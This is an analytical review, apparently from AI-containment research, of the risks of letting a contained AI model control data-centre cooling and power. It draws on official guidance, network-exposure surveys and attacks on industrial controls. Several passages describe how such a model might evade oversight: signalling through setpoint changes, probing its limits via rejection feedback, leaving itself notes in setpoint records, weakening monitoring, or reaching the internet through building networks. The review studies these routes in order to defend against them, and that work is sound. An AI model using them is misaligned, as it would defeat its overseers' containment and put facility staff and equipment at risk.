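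The review is a limited guide to current models. It includes only studies indexed by March 2026, leaves out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, and relies on one person's classification of the papers. Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models may well control a building better, which would resolve doubts about their competence but would not supply the missing safeguards. A more capable model is also harder to contain. Benitez wrote in May 2026 that very few data-centre operators were using AI agents to run physical systems.

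### The guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. The first step it recommends is to check whether an established technology would do the job before adding AI. For owners who do add AI, four of the recommendations directly concern how much control the AI has.

The agencies prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out for the AI system, so that the system does not need persistent access into the OT network, which an attacker could exploit. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer through a monitored holding area. A *one-way export* lets data leave a network but lets nothing return by the same path. In Hall One, the BMS could send readings to the model this way.

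For active control, the agencies want owners to limit what AI does without a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI updates control logic, owners should add points where a person must step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. The agencies add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

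Finally, the agencies recommend that any process using AI be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and that owners decide in advance how poorly the AI system must perform before this happens. Staff who rely on AI for years may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, so the agencies also suggest training them to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

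These measures mainly address AI that makes mistakes or that attackers manipulate. A developer worried about the model's own intentions can also use them but has to apply them more strictly. For example, the model must not be able to edit the fallback program, and the person in the loop needs information that did not come from the model.

### Whether fixed limits make setpoint control harmless

An intermediate degree of control keeps most of the savings by letting the model pick a temperature while a fixed rule rejects settings judged dangerous. There is evidence that this works for narrow controllers. Zhan and colleagues recorded no violations in 2,000 hours, and Smolaks reports that Vigilent, which has sold machine-learning controls for cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage. But these controllers were designed only to save energy. Their record shows that limits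 and fail-safes can contain errors, but it is little evidence of how well they would contain a system that looks for harmful choices within the limits.

A limit on commands does not guarantee a safe temperature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* separates constraints on actions, which a designer can guarantee, from constraints on future sensor readings, which the controller can only predict. Air at 22 °C might be fine in Hall One when the racks are half idle but too warm when they are busy. A narrow controller does not influence the workload, but the contained model's own computing produces the heat, so the model would influence both the demand for cooling and the supply. A cut-out with its own temperature sensors at the racks would protect the equipment better than a limit on the setpoint, because it responds to the heat whatever the cause.

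A range also doesn't limit how often a value changes. Frequent changes within the range could wear out valves and compressors, and they could carry information. Suppose the model may choose any half-degree step from 18 to 22 °C every five minutes, the interval Google used. It could then choose among nine values 288 times a day, sending at most about 900 bits a day to anyone who can read the BMS records. The developer could reduce this to one bit a day by allowing only two values and one decision at a fixed hour, but the controller could then respond to very little, and much of the energy saving would probably be lost.

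Where the rule is enforced matters as much as the numbers in it. Google's local system checked commands on arrival, and Equinix's gateway sits between the controller and the equipment. If the limit in Hall One existed only in the BMS software, a model that could reach the air handlers' controllers over the same network could bypass it, because those controllers accept commands from any sender. The rule has to be enforced on the only path from the model to the equipment, by a device that the model cannot reprogram.

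Equinix's gateway also reports each rejected recommendation to the controller, which learns to avoid similar ones. This feedback is helpful in a narrow controller, but a contained model could use it to learn where its limits are. Babcock and colleagues advised against letting an AI study its tripwires in detail. The developer could instead send rejections to staff and leave the existing setpoint in place.

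Limits on a system's control also tend to loosen over time. DeepMind's system began by giving advice, took over the controls when operators asked for less work, and was due to get a wider operating range once it had performed well. Each step was reasonable for a system whose main risk was error, because good performance is evidence that errors are rare. Good performance is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model might behave well only until it has more control. The developer of Hall One would need to treat every request for a wider range as a new decision about containment, even when the people asking only want to save energy.

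## Building networks as a link to the outside

The contained model in Hall One would need a connection to the BMS to choose setpoints or send commands, and the BMS is already connected to the cooling contractor. Building networks often have several links to other networks, and the staff who protect the computers may not know about all of them.

### Why building networks are rarely isolated

The U.S. Department of Energy describes building controls as "once siloed and unconnected". It attributes their growing connectivity to technologies such as remote monitoring and grid services, in which a building adjusts its electricity use to help the power grid. In August 2026, NIST warned that the risk of attack rises significantly as operators connect building controls to corporate networks and the cloud.

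Remote maintenance is one common link. A company that services chillers can diagnose many faults from its own office, which is quicker and cheaper than sending someone. Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025), based on the consultancy's own assessments of building controls, reports that vendors often have remote access for diagnostics and updates, often without a strong password policy. Kroll also found that default passwords were still in use and that most installations had no central log of security events. If someone stole the contractor's password for Hall One, the developer might never find out.

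Operators also send building data to cloud services, which analyse it for signs of wear or wasted energy. Most network connections also carry replies, though staff may think of such a link as only sending reports out. Some services return commands, as Google's cooling software did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) counts any connection that leaves the OT network as external, including one to a vendor. By that definition, Hall One's remote login is an external connection even if the contractor uses it only twice a year.

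Some building controls have their own internet connection. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a 2026 study from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, examined building and industrial controls near US data centres that anyone could reach over the internet. Most of these controls used ordinary business internet lines rather than a data centre's network. Facilities teams often install such systems without the IT department and use whatever internet service is available in the plant room, so the firewalls that protect the servers don't protect the chillers. In a rented hall, the landlord usually runs the cooling and power, and the tenant may have no right to inspect the connections.

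Two networks can also meet at a shared switch, the device that joins computers into a network. One switch can carry several networks and keep them apart through its settings, which saves cabling. The networks are still physically connected, so this is not an air gap, and a mistake in the settings can merge them. Claroty describes flat networks, which lack even this separation, as prevalent in data centres. On a flat network, any device can exchange messages with any other.

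Old equipment makes all these links riskier, because a controller that cannot authenticate commands will accept them from anyone who can reach it. Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s. In February 2026, CISA published a guide explaining why so few operators use them, based on interviews in sectors such as water, energy and transport. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators told CISA that upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself. They also worried that an expired digital certificate might make a device ignore a critical safety message.

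A cheaper option is to put a gateway in front of the old equipment to check messages, but the devices behind it still accept messages without checking them. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) predicts that industry will be dealing with insecure protocols for decades. CISA's interviews did not cover commercial buildings, but the same difficulties probably apply there because the equipment is similar and also stays in service for a long time.

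### How one cable ends the air gap in Hall One

Hall One starts with separate networks for the model's computers and the building's equipment. The contractor's office can reach the building network over the internet.

Suppose the developer runs a cable from the model's network to the BMS server so that the model can choose setpoints. That server is connected to the contractor's office, which is on the internet, so the model's computers now have an indirect connection to the internet. An indirect connection removes the air gap, however many machines lie in between, even though nobody has connected the model to the internet directly or changed the contractor's login.

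The developer could configure the BMS server not to forward traffic, which would prevent the model and the contractor from contacting each other directly. This protection is weaker than the physical separation it replaces, which left no connection for an intruder or the model to use, because the model's isolation now depends on the settings of a building server that a cooling company helps to maintain.

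The two networks could also become connected by accident. Suppose the AI team wants to know how much electricity each row of racks uses, so it connects the power distribution units to its own switches. The facilities team already reads the same units through the BMS. Each connection is sensible on its own, but together they put the units on both networks. Both teams may miss this because each keeps a plan of only its own network. Facility integration can therefore begin before anyone has decided to give the model any control.

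### What "one hop" means

The most detailed public figures on such indirect links come from Claroty's July 2026 study of about 750,000 devices at what the company calls the world's biggest data centre facilities. About 174,600 of them are infrastructure devices, which include power, cooling and fire equipment. The study says only 0.4% of the infrastructure devices were directly exposed to the internet, although its count of 993 works out at nearly 0.6%. But 18% were one hop from an exposed system.

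A device is directly exposed if someone on the public internet can contact it. It is one hop away if it is not directly exposed but communicates with a device that is. In Hall One, the BMS server accepts logins over the internet, so it is directly exposed even though it requires a password. The controller of air handler 3 takes its setpoints from that server, so it is one hop away. The accelerators have no path to the internet until the developer connects them to the BMS server, which puts them one hop away too.

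Claroty's counts vary a good deal by type of equipment:

| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41%) |
| Cooling systems | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (33%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (20%) |
| Building management systems | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (14%) |
| All infrastructure devices | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18%) |

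A scan from the internet is a poor test of isolation. It would have found none of these power monitoring devices, yet a fifth of them were next to a machine it could have found.

Claroty defines "one hop" in two ways, however. In some places it means next to a system that is exposed to the internet, and in others it means next to a system that makes risky outbound connections. Claroty's announcement (2026) also describes its figures for power distribution (41%) and cooling (32%) as covering devices either directly exposed or one hop away. Including the directly exposed devices barely changes the numbers, because there are so few of them, but the difference between inbound and outbound connections matters for containment. A thief outside needs a machine that accepts connections from the internet, while a model trying to send something out needs one that already sends data to the internet,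 which may refuse all inbound connections.

Ordinary security advice focuses on keeping intruders out. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners published *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controls, summarises one of these principles as forcing all traffic to be outbound-only. This is sensible for a factory, but a building network that followed the advice perfectly could still give a contained model a way to send data out.

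The number of hops is also a poor guide to how hard each one is. An intruder would first have to take over the exposed machine and then get the next device to obey. The second step may need no password, since 88% of the building management systems in Claroty's data communicated over insecure protocols. Firmware, the software built into a device, was also out of date on 40% of the systems. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the machine in the middle, and Claroty does not report how well defended those machines were. It also does not report how many of the remaining devices were two hops away and how many had no path to the internet.

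### Two other surveys

*Building Management System Exposures* (2025), an earlier study by Claroty, looked at more than 467,000 building management devices in 529 organisations, including data centres, shops, hotels, factories and hospitals. It found that 75% of the organisations had devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. In 51% of the organisations, some of the affected devices were also insecurely connected to the internet.

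These figures look far worse than Claroty's 2026 figure of about 1% mainly because they count organisations, whereas the 2026 figure counts building management devices with a known exploited vulnerability. The organisations in the 2025 study had nearly 900 devices each on average. If 1% of devices had such a flaw, an average organisation would have about nine of them, and almost every organisation would have at least one. So the 75% does not mean that most building devices had such a flaw, and the two studies do not show that security improved between 2025 and 2026. The count by organisation still matters for containment, because a single badly placed device can be enough to connect two networks.

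TrendAI researchers used a public catalogue of internet-connected devices to look for building and industrial controls within a kilometre of 1,063 US data centres. They discarded decoys and other false matches, which reduced nearly 74,000 records to 6,300 devices. Most of these used BACnet or another building protocol, and only 159 used Modbus.

TrendAI found exposed devices near 13.1% of data centres with permits from 2021 onwards, against 4.9% of those with permits from before 2010. Its researchers suggest that companies now build in a hurry, and that modern building controls are ready for remote access, whereas older ones were often unconnected by default. Both explanations are plausible, but the percentages come from only 43 newer and 13 older sites, and about nine in ten data centres overall had no exposed device nearby.

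The location data also has a serious problem. TrendAI knew only where internet providers had registered the devices' addresses, which is often a point near the centre of a city. The 15 largest clusters held 92% of the devices, so a controller that appears to be next to a data centre might be in an office block on the other side of town. The difference between old and new sites could partly reflect how close to these points companies happened to build.

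An insecure heating controller across town is no threat to a data centre's chillers unless something connects the two. TrendAI acknowledges that it cannot place devices in particular buildings, but argues, unconvincingly, that this strengthens its core finding because the devices are real and operate in the same areas as data centres. The 16 exposed devices made by companies that specialise in cooling and power for data centres are better evidence. Some of these probably belong to data centres, although the same equipment could serve a server room in an ordinary office.

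### Weaknesses in official advisories

Government agencies publish advisories when a researcher or manufacturer reports a flaw in a product. These are useful because they describe particular products and don't depend on a survey's sample. Joint government guidance from January 2025, available from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists common weaknesses in operational technology (OT) products: weak authentication, known software flaws, limited logging, insecure default settings and passwords, and insecure old protocols.

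Advisories from 2026 describe the same kinds of weakness in building controls. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026) reports a March advisory on a BMS controller that lacked authentication for a critical function. CISA's *ICSA-26-078-08* covers a building-automation server that could accept a false identity and sent sensitive information unencrypted. CISA knew of no attacks using these flaws. CISA's *ICSA-26-071-01* concerns cooling controllers with credentials written into their software. The maker, Trane Technologies, also lists weak encryption and missing authorisation.

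Missing authorisation, where a system does not check whether a person or program is allowed to give a command, is especially relevant to facility integration. Suppose the developer of Hall One creates a BMS account for the model that may change only the setpoint of air handler 3. If the BMS does not check permissions properly, the model might be able to do much more with the account. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) describes an August advisory on a related problem, in which a user with few privileges could interfere with other users' sessions and possibly gain unauthorised control of the building. It also reports a flaw that let a malformed message crash a building controller, which someone then had to restart by hand.

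Data centre equipment can also have security flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–265)* (2026) lists data centre management software among the affected products. TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption, create safety hazards* reports that Claroty found severe flaws in cooling controllers and in the network cards of backup power supplies. The makers fixed these flaws before Claroty published its findings.

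A product may have a long list of advisories because researchers examined it more closely, not because it is worse than its competitors. Patches help only if someone installs them. TrendAI found 237 controllers from one maker that all appeared to have a critical flaw, although a patch had been available for more than six years. Another 548 devices were too old to receive more patches. Updating causes downtime, which gives a cautious operator a reason to delay, particularly if the cooling works well.

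### How much the surveys establish

The companies behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. Claroty sells protection for this kind of equipment, Kroll sells assessments, and TrendAI's recommendations repeatedly point readers to its own products. Their counts may still be accurate, and not all of them are alarming. Claroty, for instance, found very little direct exposure and few building management systems with known exploited vulnerabilities. But the companies also chose what to call risky, and "one hop" is a broad category that makes the problem look large.

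The sample is a bigger problem. Claroty does not say how many sites its 2026 study covers or how it selected them. If the data come from Claroty's customers, those customers could be more careful than other operators, or they might have bought protection because they already had problems. A few large sites could also dominate the results. A big data centre may have thousands of power distribution units, so the 2,668 that were one hop from an exposed system might belong to a handful of operators with the same bad network design. The 41% is a share of devices, not of data centres. The study also gives inconsistent counts of building management systems, with 39,335 in one part and 66,395 in another.

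A device can also be exposed without being compromised. A well-maintained firewall may keep intruders from ever reaching a device that is one hop from the internet. Attackers have entered company networks through heating contractors, but none of these surveys measured how often an exposed building device leads to a successful attack.

Some conclusions do not depend on the survey samples. Traditional BACnet and Modbus were designed without authentication, and CISA found through interviews why operators are slow to replace such protocols. Government agencies in several countries treat vendor access and cloud links as normal features of OT. The surveys provide reasonable evidence that direct exposure is rare and indirect connection fairly common in large data centres, although the exact rates are uncertain.

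This evidence is enough for a developer to assume that a building network has a path to the internet until someone has checked. The developer of Hall One can trace the cables and ask the contractor, so it doesn't need to know the true percentage for the whole industry. The surveys are more useful for showing what this check could miss, such as a second internet line in the plant room or a sensor gateway that sends data to the cloud.

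### Whether a purpose-built site would differ

The surveys mostly describe commercial buildings and data centres whose operators wanted remote access. A developer building a site for contained models could do without remote access. Contractors would come in person, staff would check updates and then carry them in, and the BMS would have no link to the cloud or to the company's offices. Connecting the model to this BMS would not end the air gap, because the building network would have no outside connection.

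Such a site would be better protected than Hall One but harder to run. Faults would take longer to diagnose, and the site would need more skilled staff. The developer would also have to buy equipment designed for remote monitoring and make sure that feature was disabled on every unit. Maintenance would still create temporary connections. A contractor may plug a laptop into a chiller the day after using it on the internet, and anything the laptop picked up online could reach the chiller.

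A purpose-built site would also have to stay isolated for the 10 to 15 years that its building equipment is in service, while contractors change, parts fail and managers look for savings. For example, a technician might fit a replacement chiller controller with a built-in mobile modem and leave the modem on so the maker can monitor the unit. This mistake would expose the cooling system and, if the developer had connected the building network to the model's network, would also end the model's air gap. The people responsible for the model may not know that this has happened.

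## What attacks on building and industrial controls have shown

Surveys of building networks count the devices an intruder might reach. Attacks on buildings, utilities and factories give some evidence of what intruders do with such devices. None of the attackers was a contained model, and few of the targets were data centres, but much of the equipment was similar to Hall One's. The National Academies white paper notes that a limited number of suppliers serve all industries, so a building may use the same controllers as an Iranian enrichment plant that attackers sabotaged.

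### Links that nobody treated as a way in

In November and December 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. They reportedly used a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor. According to the contractor's own statement, published by the blogger Dissent (2014) in *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*, Fazio's connection to Target was only for billing, contracts and project management, and it did not remotely monitor or control any of Target's cooling. The common description of the theft as a break-in through the air conditioning is therefore misleading.

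The damage was so large because little separated this connection from the rest of the company. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses, concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems. Target had passed the card industry's security assessment in September 2013, but it also seems to have ignored several automatic warnings. Krebs on Security's *Inside Target Corp., Days After 2013 Breach* (2015) reported that a confidential review had found nothing inside the network that would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. In a 2017 settlement with 47 US states, Target agreed to separate its card systems from its other networks and tighten access controls. In Hall One, a developer who checked only the contractor's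 maintenance login could miss an invoicing account that posed the same risk.

The exposure of a Google office in Sydney did no harm, but it shows that even a company with exceptionally good security staff can leave building controls exposed. In May 2013, two researchers from the security company Cylance found the office's BMS on the public internet. Cylance's *Google's Buildings Hackable* (2013) explains that the system turned up in a broad scan for industrial controls, not a search for Google. According to *Google Left Heating Cooling System Open to Hackers*, the software was slightly out of date. The researchers wrote that Google quickly took the system offline once they reported it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers hack Google’s Australian office building* notes that the same pair had criticised the software's maker the year before for responding slowly to reports of flaws.

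Some network connections stay in place after they are no longer needed. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) describes a European building management firm that lost control of a building's automation. The firm believed the attackers had come in through a network gateway that builders had needed during construction. Nobody remembered to remove it when the building was handed over.

On 29 December 2025, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The operators recovered quickly and the heating stayed on. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, traces the intrusion to a private mobile network that the electricity distributor used to communicate with energy sites. Investigators ruled out their initial suspicion that someone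 had accidentally put a controller on the internet. A configuration mistake allowed any device on the mobile network to contact any other, so the attackers could cross from a wind farm to the heat plant. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the two sites were unrelated apart from this shared network.

CERT Polska found the same configuration at many other Polish organisations and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises operators to stop devices on such networks from contacting one another, and to trust a private network they don't control no more than the internet. Hall One could have a similar link if the electricity supplier fitted a meter with its own SIM card and the facilities team connected that meter to the BMS.

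### Stuxnet and the air gap at Natanz

An air gap would rule out all of these links, but people can still carry malicious software across it. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no internet connection. According to most accounts, it arrived on removable drives or contractors' equipment. A common estimate is that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. The operators' screens showed normal readings while the machines were failing.

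Stuxnet relied on the routine transfer of files and tools by hand, which any isolated site needs in some form. Siemens, which made the controllers, released software to detect and remove Stuxnet, and removable drives became a standard concern in industrial security. Hall One's staff already check drives, and Stuxnet gives them good reason to check maintenance laptops just as carefully.

Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, which is how researchers found it. These copies may have come from contractors' infected computers rather than from the plant, so they do not prove that the program crossed the air gap from the inside.

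Stuxnet's makers could not control it once it was on an isolated network, so it is the closest of these cases to a contained model acting alone. However, its makers had studied the plant in detail and planned the attack in advance, whereas a model would have to learn about its building from its training, documents or the readings it receives.

### Attacks on backup power and safety systems

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies for several hours. The National Academies white paper attributes the attack to the Russian government. It reports that before attacking the grid, the attackers interfered with a communications centre's uninterruptible power supply to make it harder for people to communicate afterwards. They could do this because the power supply could be managed over a network, which is convenient for maintenance.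 They also permanently disabled some communication devices at substations.

Staff restored power by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The companies' control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Manual operation succeeded because it did not depend on anything the attackers had reached. In Hall One, a shared uninterruptible power supply (UPS) could expose the model's monitoring in the same way as a shared air handler.

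Trouble with backup power can also cause damage far from the batteries. The white paper describes a 2010 accident in San Bruno, California, in which work on a UPS left a gas pipeline's control system short of power. The control logic responded by opening valves, and the extra pressure burst a weak pipe and destroyed a neighbourhood. A person who checked only whether the UPS could keep the computers running would have missed the danger.

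In 2017, attackers used malicious software known as Triton to tamper with the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system had its own controllers, which were designed to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. US prosecutors, who charged a Russian researcher in 2022, said the attackers meant to disable the system but instead caused a fault that made it shut the plant down twice. Nobody was hurt. Had the attackers succeeded, the failure might have gone unnoticed until the plant needed the safety system.

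The safety controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attackers could also reach the controllers over a network. The main lessons for operators were to keep the switch locked and to separate safety systems from other controls.

The same simple protection came up again in 2026. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) summarises a US government warning about attacks on controllers at water, energy and government facilities. Attackers believed to have links to Iran had copied the controllers' project files and altered the data on operators' screens. The agencies advised owners to take the controllers off the public internet and, on certain models, to set the physical switch so that the controller only runs its existing program. Because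 the switch is physical, neither a hacker nor an AI model can turn it over a network.

### Ordinary commands from the wrong sender

Several attackers have done harm by sending equipment the kinds of commands it receives every day. In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left residents without heat in freezing weather. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City’s Residents Without Heating* reports that the facility served 600 apartment buildings and that the problem took almost two days to fix. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* gives a much smaller figure from Ukraine's security service, more than 600 households. The malware communicated with heating controllers over Modbus, a protocol that does not check who sent a command. Dragos, which analysed the malware, recommended separating control equipment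 more strongly from other networks.

In April 2025, someone opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released extra water for about four hours. The valve worked as designed, and nobody was hurt. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) describes the attack as apparently low-tech and links it to automation equipment on the public internet.

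In the most destructive recent case, the cold rooms of an Israeli food plant began to warm in May 2026. Its operators called in refrigeration engineers, who expected a mechanical fault. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that the engineers found someone had changed the setpoints and safety limits, misused the valves, and locked them out of the central controller. The attack destroyed three compressors and vented refrigerant into the air. Profero, a security company, blames a group directed by the Iranian state.

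The attackers used the controllers' normal functions and a good understanding of refrigeration, so they did not need malicious software on the controllers. They could also change the safety limits through the same controllers that ran the plant, so those limits offered no protection once the attackers had control. In Hall One, a 22 °C limit stored in the controller of air handler 3 would have the same weakness.

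Engineers got the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems working that night because the attackers had changed only its parameters. On the newer system, the attackers had also erased the configuration that maps each wire to its sensor or motor, so engineers spent days tracing every wire in the panel. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, the engineers also could not find identical compressors and had to rework much of the system. A developer who lets a model change control logic as well as setpoints risks a similarly slow recovery.

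### Owners locked out of their own equipment

In October 2021, an engineering firm in Germany lost contact with hundreds of automation devices it had installed in an office building. Attackers had wiped about three-quarters of the devices and locked them with a password feature designed to prevent tampering. According to Dark Reading, staff had to switch the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers, and several weeks passed before specialists at Limes Security recovered the password. The attackers left no ransom note, and the devices kept no logs, so nobody knows who did it or why.

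The devices used KNX, a building-automation protocol common in Europe. CISA's *KNX Protocol*, a 2023 advisory, warns that owners may have no way to reset a locked device. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) reports that CISA added this weakness to its list of actively exploited flaws in July 2026. There is no software patch, because the weakness is part of the standard, and scans still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the internet. The official advice is still for installers to set a password, write it down and give it to the owner.

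The Polish heat plant recovered much faster because it had backups. The attackers had locked the controllers with new passwords, so staff reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded saved copies of the control logic. The reset also erased the controllers' logs. Investigators could recover nothing from the device the attackers had entered through, because the attackers had damaged it too badly. The Record reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that preserved its event log through a reset.

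The plant's operators nearly missed the attack. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of other attacks that day, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. If a contained model interfered with a chiller in Hall One, staff might well blame a maintenance error at first too, and there might be no other incidents to make them doubt it.

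The other attacks that day hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a larger heat plant serving nearly half a million customers. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers damaged control devices at the wind and solar sites, which cut off the sites' communication with the grid companies. A US alert, *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, confirms that the sites kept producing electricity even though operators could no longer monitor or control them. At the larger heat plant, intruders had stolen sensitive information during months of access, but security software blocked their attempt to destroy data. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. Poland and its allies have since linked the main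 attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service, though CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

### How often attackers damaged equipment

Leaving out the Google office, which nobody attacked, these cases fall into four groups by their worst known physical effect.

| Worst physical effect | Cases |
|---|---|
| None reported | Target, the larger Polish heat plant, US controllers in 2026 |
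| Loss of control or service | German office building, Saudi petrochemical plant, Lviv heating, Norwegian dam |
| Damage to control or communication devices | Ukrainian grid in 2015, Polish wind and solar sites, the smaller Polish heat plant |
| Destruction of machinery | Natanz, Israeli food plant |

Attackers destroyed machinery in two of the twelve cases. The cases were chosen for their lessons, and dramatic attacks get more attention, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often such destruction happens in general. In a broader count, Ginter and colleagues found 57 publicly recorded cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Their count includes halted production and delays, even if the attackers only reached office computers. Most of the attacks over recent years were ransomware, in which criminals disable a company's computers and demand payment. Deliberate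 misuse of equipment such as a valve or a chiller is much rarer.

Attacks by states and politically motivated hackers, who are more likely to want a physical effect, doubled to 14 in 2025. Even this count includes a ship that ran aground because of satellite-navigation jamming. Ginter's employer sells one-way network hardware, so it benefits from concern about such attacks. But the report lists every incident it counts, and its totals are probably too low because it includes only public cases.

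Data centres hardly appear in the public record of such attacks. The National Academies white paper mentions in passing, without a date or place, a hacker who shut down a data centre's cooling and destroyed many computers. In April 2026, the Russian group Killnet claimed access to 120,000 uninterruptible power supplies on 6,000 networks. Claroty repeats the claim from the threat intelligence company Vecert, which also said that the group had attacked a French data centre and the backup-power supplier Alpha Technologies. No authority appears to have confirmed this access. The Record's *Russian hacker group Killnet returns with new identity* notes that independent analysts had not confirmed the group's earlier claim to have hacked Ukraine's drone-tracking system either.

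The public record is also biased towards attacks that somebody noticed. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes fast16, a program from 2005 that introduced small errors into engineering simulations, including simulations of nuclear explosions. Researchers did not document it publicly until about twenty years later. A model that varied a hall's temperature slightly to send information would do no visible damage, and nobody would record the attack unless they were already looking for it.

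### How a contained model differs from these attackers

All these attackers started outside the systems they wanted to reach and spent much of their effort getting in. A contained model that controlled the chillers would already be inside, with a valid account. Staff would expect commands from it, so a harmful command might attract less suspicion than a login from an unknown address. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant explored for 11 days before they acted, and a model that had been adjusting the cooling for months would have far more information about the equipment than they did.

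In other ways, the model would be much weaker than human attackers, who can rent servers, write software, recruit help and try again after a failure. The intruders at the larger Polish plant may have first gained access nine months before their destructive attempt. A model has only the computing time and tools that its developer provides. The developer also has more control over the model than the Polish authorities had over the people attacking their power plants, because it can restart the model, record what it does and test it repeatedly in a simulated building.

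Connecting the model to its facility could undo these restrictions. Suppose the developer of Hall One restarts the model after every decision so that it cannot carry out a plan over several weeks. If the model can read the BMS's record of its earlier setpoints, it might leave itself notes in the numbers it chooses. The developer would have to withhold that record or limit which setpoints the model can choose. The connection could also give the model accomplices, such as a technician who follows its advice or a thief who has broken into the BMS.

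A lack of hacking tools would do little to protect a building that the model already had permission to control. The Israeli case shows that ordinary commands and engineering knowledge can be enough to destroy machinery. General-purpose models have some of that knowledge. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes an attacker who used Claude and GPT-4.1 against a Mexican water utility in the winter of 2025–26. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's control equipment as a valuable target, but the attempt to log in failed. A person directed the attack, so it is not evidence of what models would choose to do themselves.

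The likely aims differ too. Many of these attackers wanted disruption, so the loss of a turbine or compressor served their purpose. A model running in Hall One needs the hall's power and cooling, so wrecking the chillers would usually stop the model too. If it misused the building, it might have more to gain from quietly weakening its monitoring or passing information out. The cases provide less evidence about this sort of misuse. Target is the main exception, since its attackers collected 11 gigabytes of stolen data over two weeks while warnings went unanswered. The weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would be about ninety times as large.

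The incidents are therefore good evidence that building connections get overlooked, that attackers can reach safety and backup systems, and that normal commands can do serious damage. They support what the case against facility control assumes about buildings. They can't be used to estimate how likely a model is to misuse its access, because that depends on the model.

Better passwords and two-step logins would have hindered several of these attackers but do nothing against a model that has its own account. Physical key switches, breakers that staff can operate by hand, and backups of control logic that the model cannot alter would help against both. So would following CERT Polska's advice to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. In Hall One, this would mean reporting every unexplained chiller fault to the people responsible for containment and saving the logs before anyone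 resets the controller.

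## Safeguards that depend on the building

The safety limits at the Israeli food plant failed because they were stored in the controllers that the attackers had taken over. A developer can make the same mistake with a contained model. If something goes wrong in Hall One, staff can cut the power, enter the room, or check the cameras and door logs, but all of these rely on building equipment, and a model that controls that equipment can interfere with them.

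### Independence and common causes of failure

To check whether a safeguard in Hall One would still work against a hostile model, the developer can list everything the safeguard needs, such as electricity, cooling, a network, a sensor or a login, and cross out whatever the model can control. If the safeguard cannot work with what remains, it depends on the model.

A *common cause of failure* is a single fault or action that disables two or more protections at once. Suppose the camera server and the computer that records the model's activity draw power from the same distribution unit. One open breaker could then disable both, even though they appear as separate protections on a list of safeguards.

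Even a small overlap between two protections can make a joint failure much more likely. If each fails on one occasion in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together about once in 10,000 occasions. Engineers often describe the overlap with a *beta factor*, the share of one protection's failures that also disable the other. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail about once in 1,700 occasions, or roughly six times as often. These figures assume that faults happen by chance, but a hostile model that controlled the shared breaker could cause the joint failure at any time.

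### Why industrial plants separate control from shutdown

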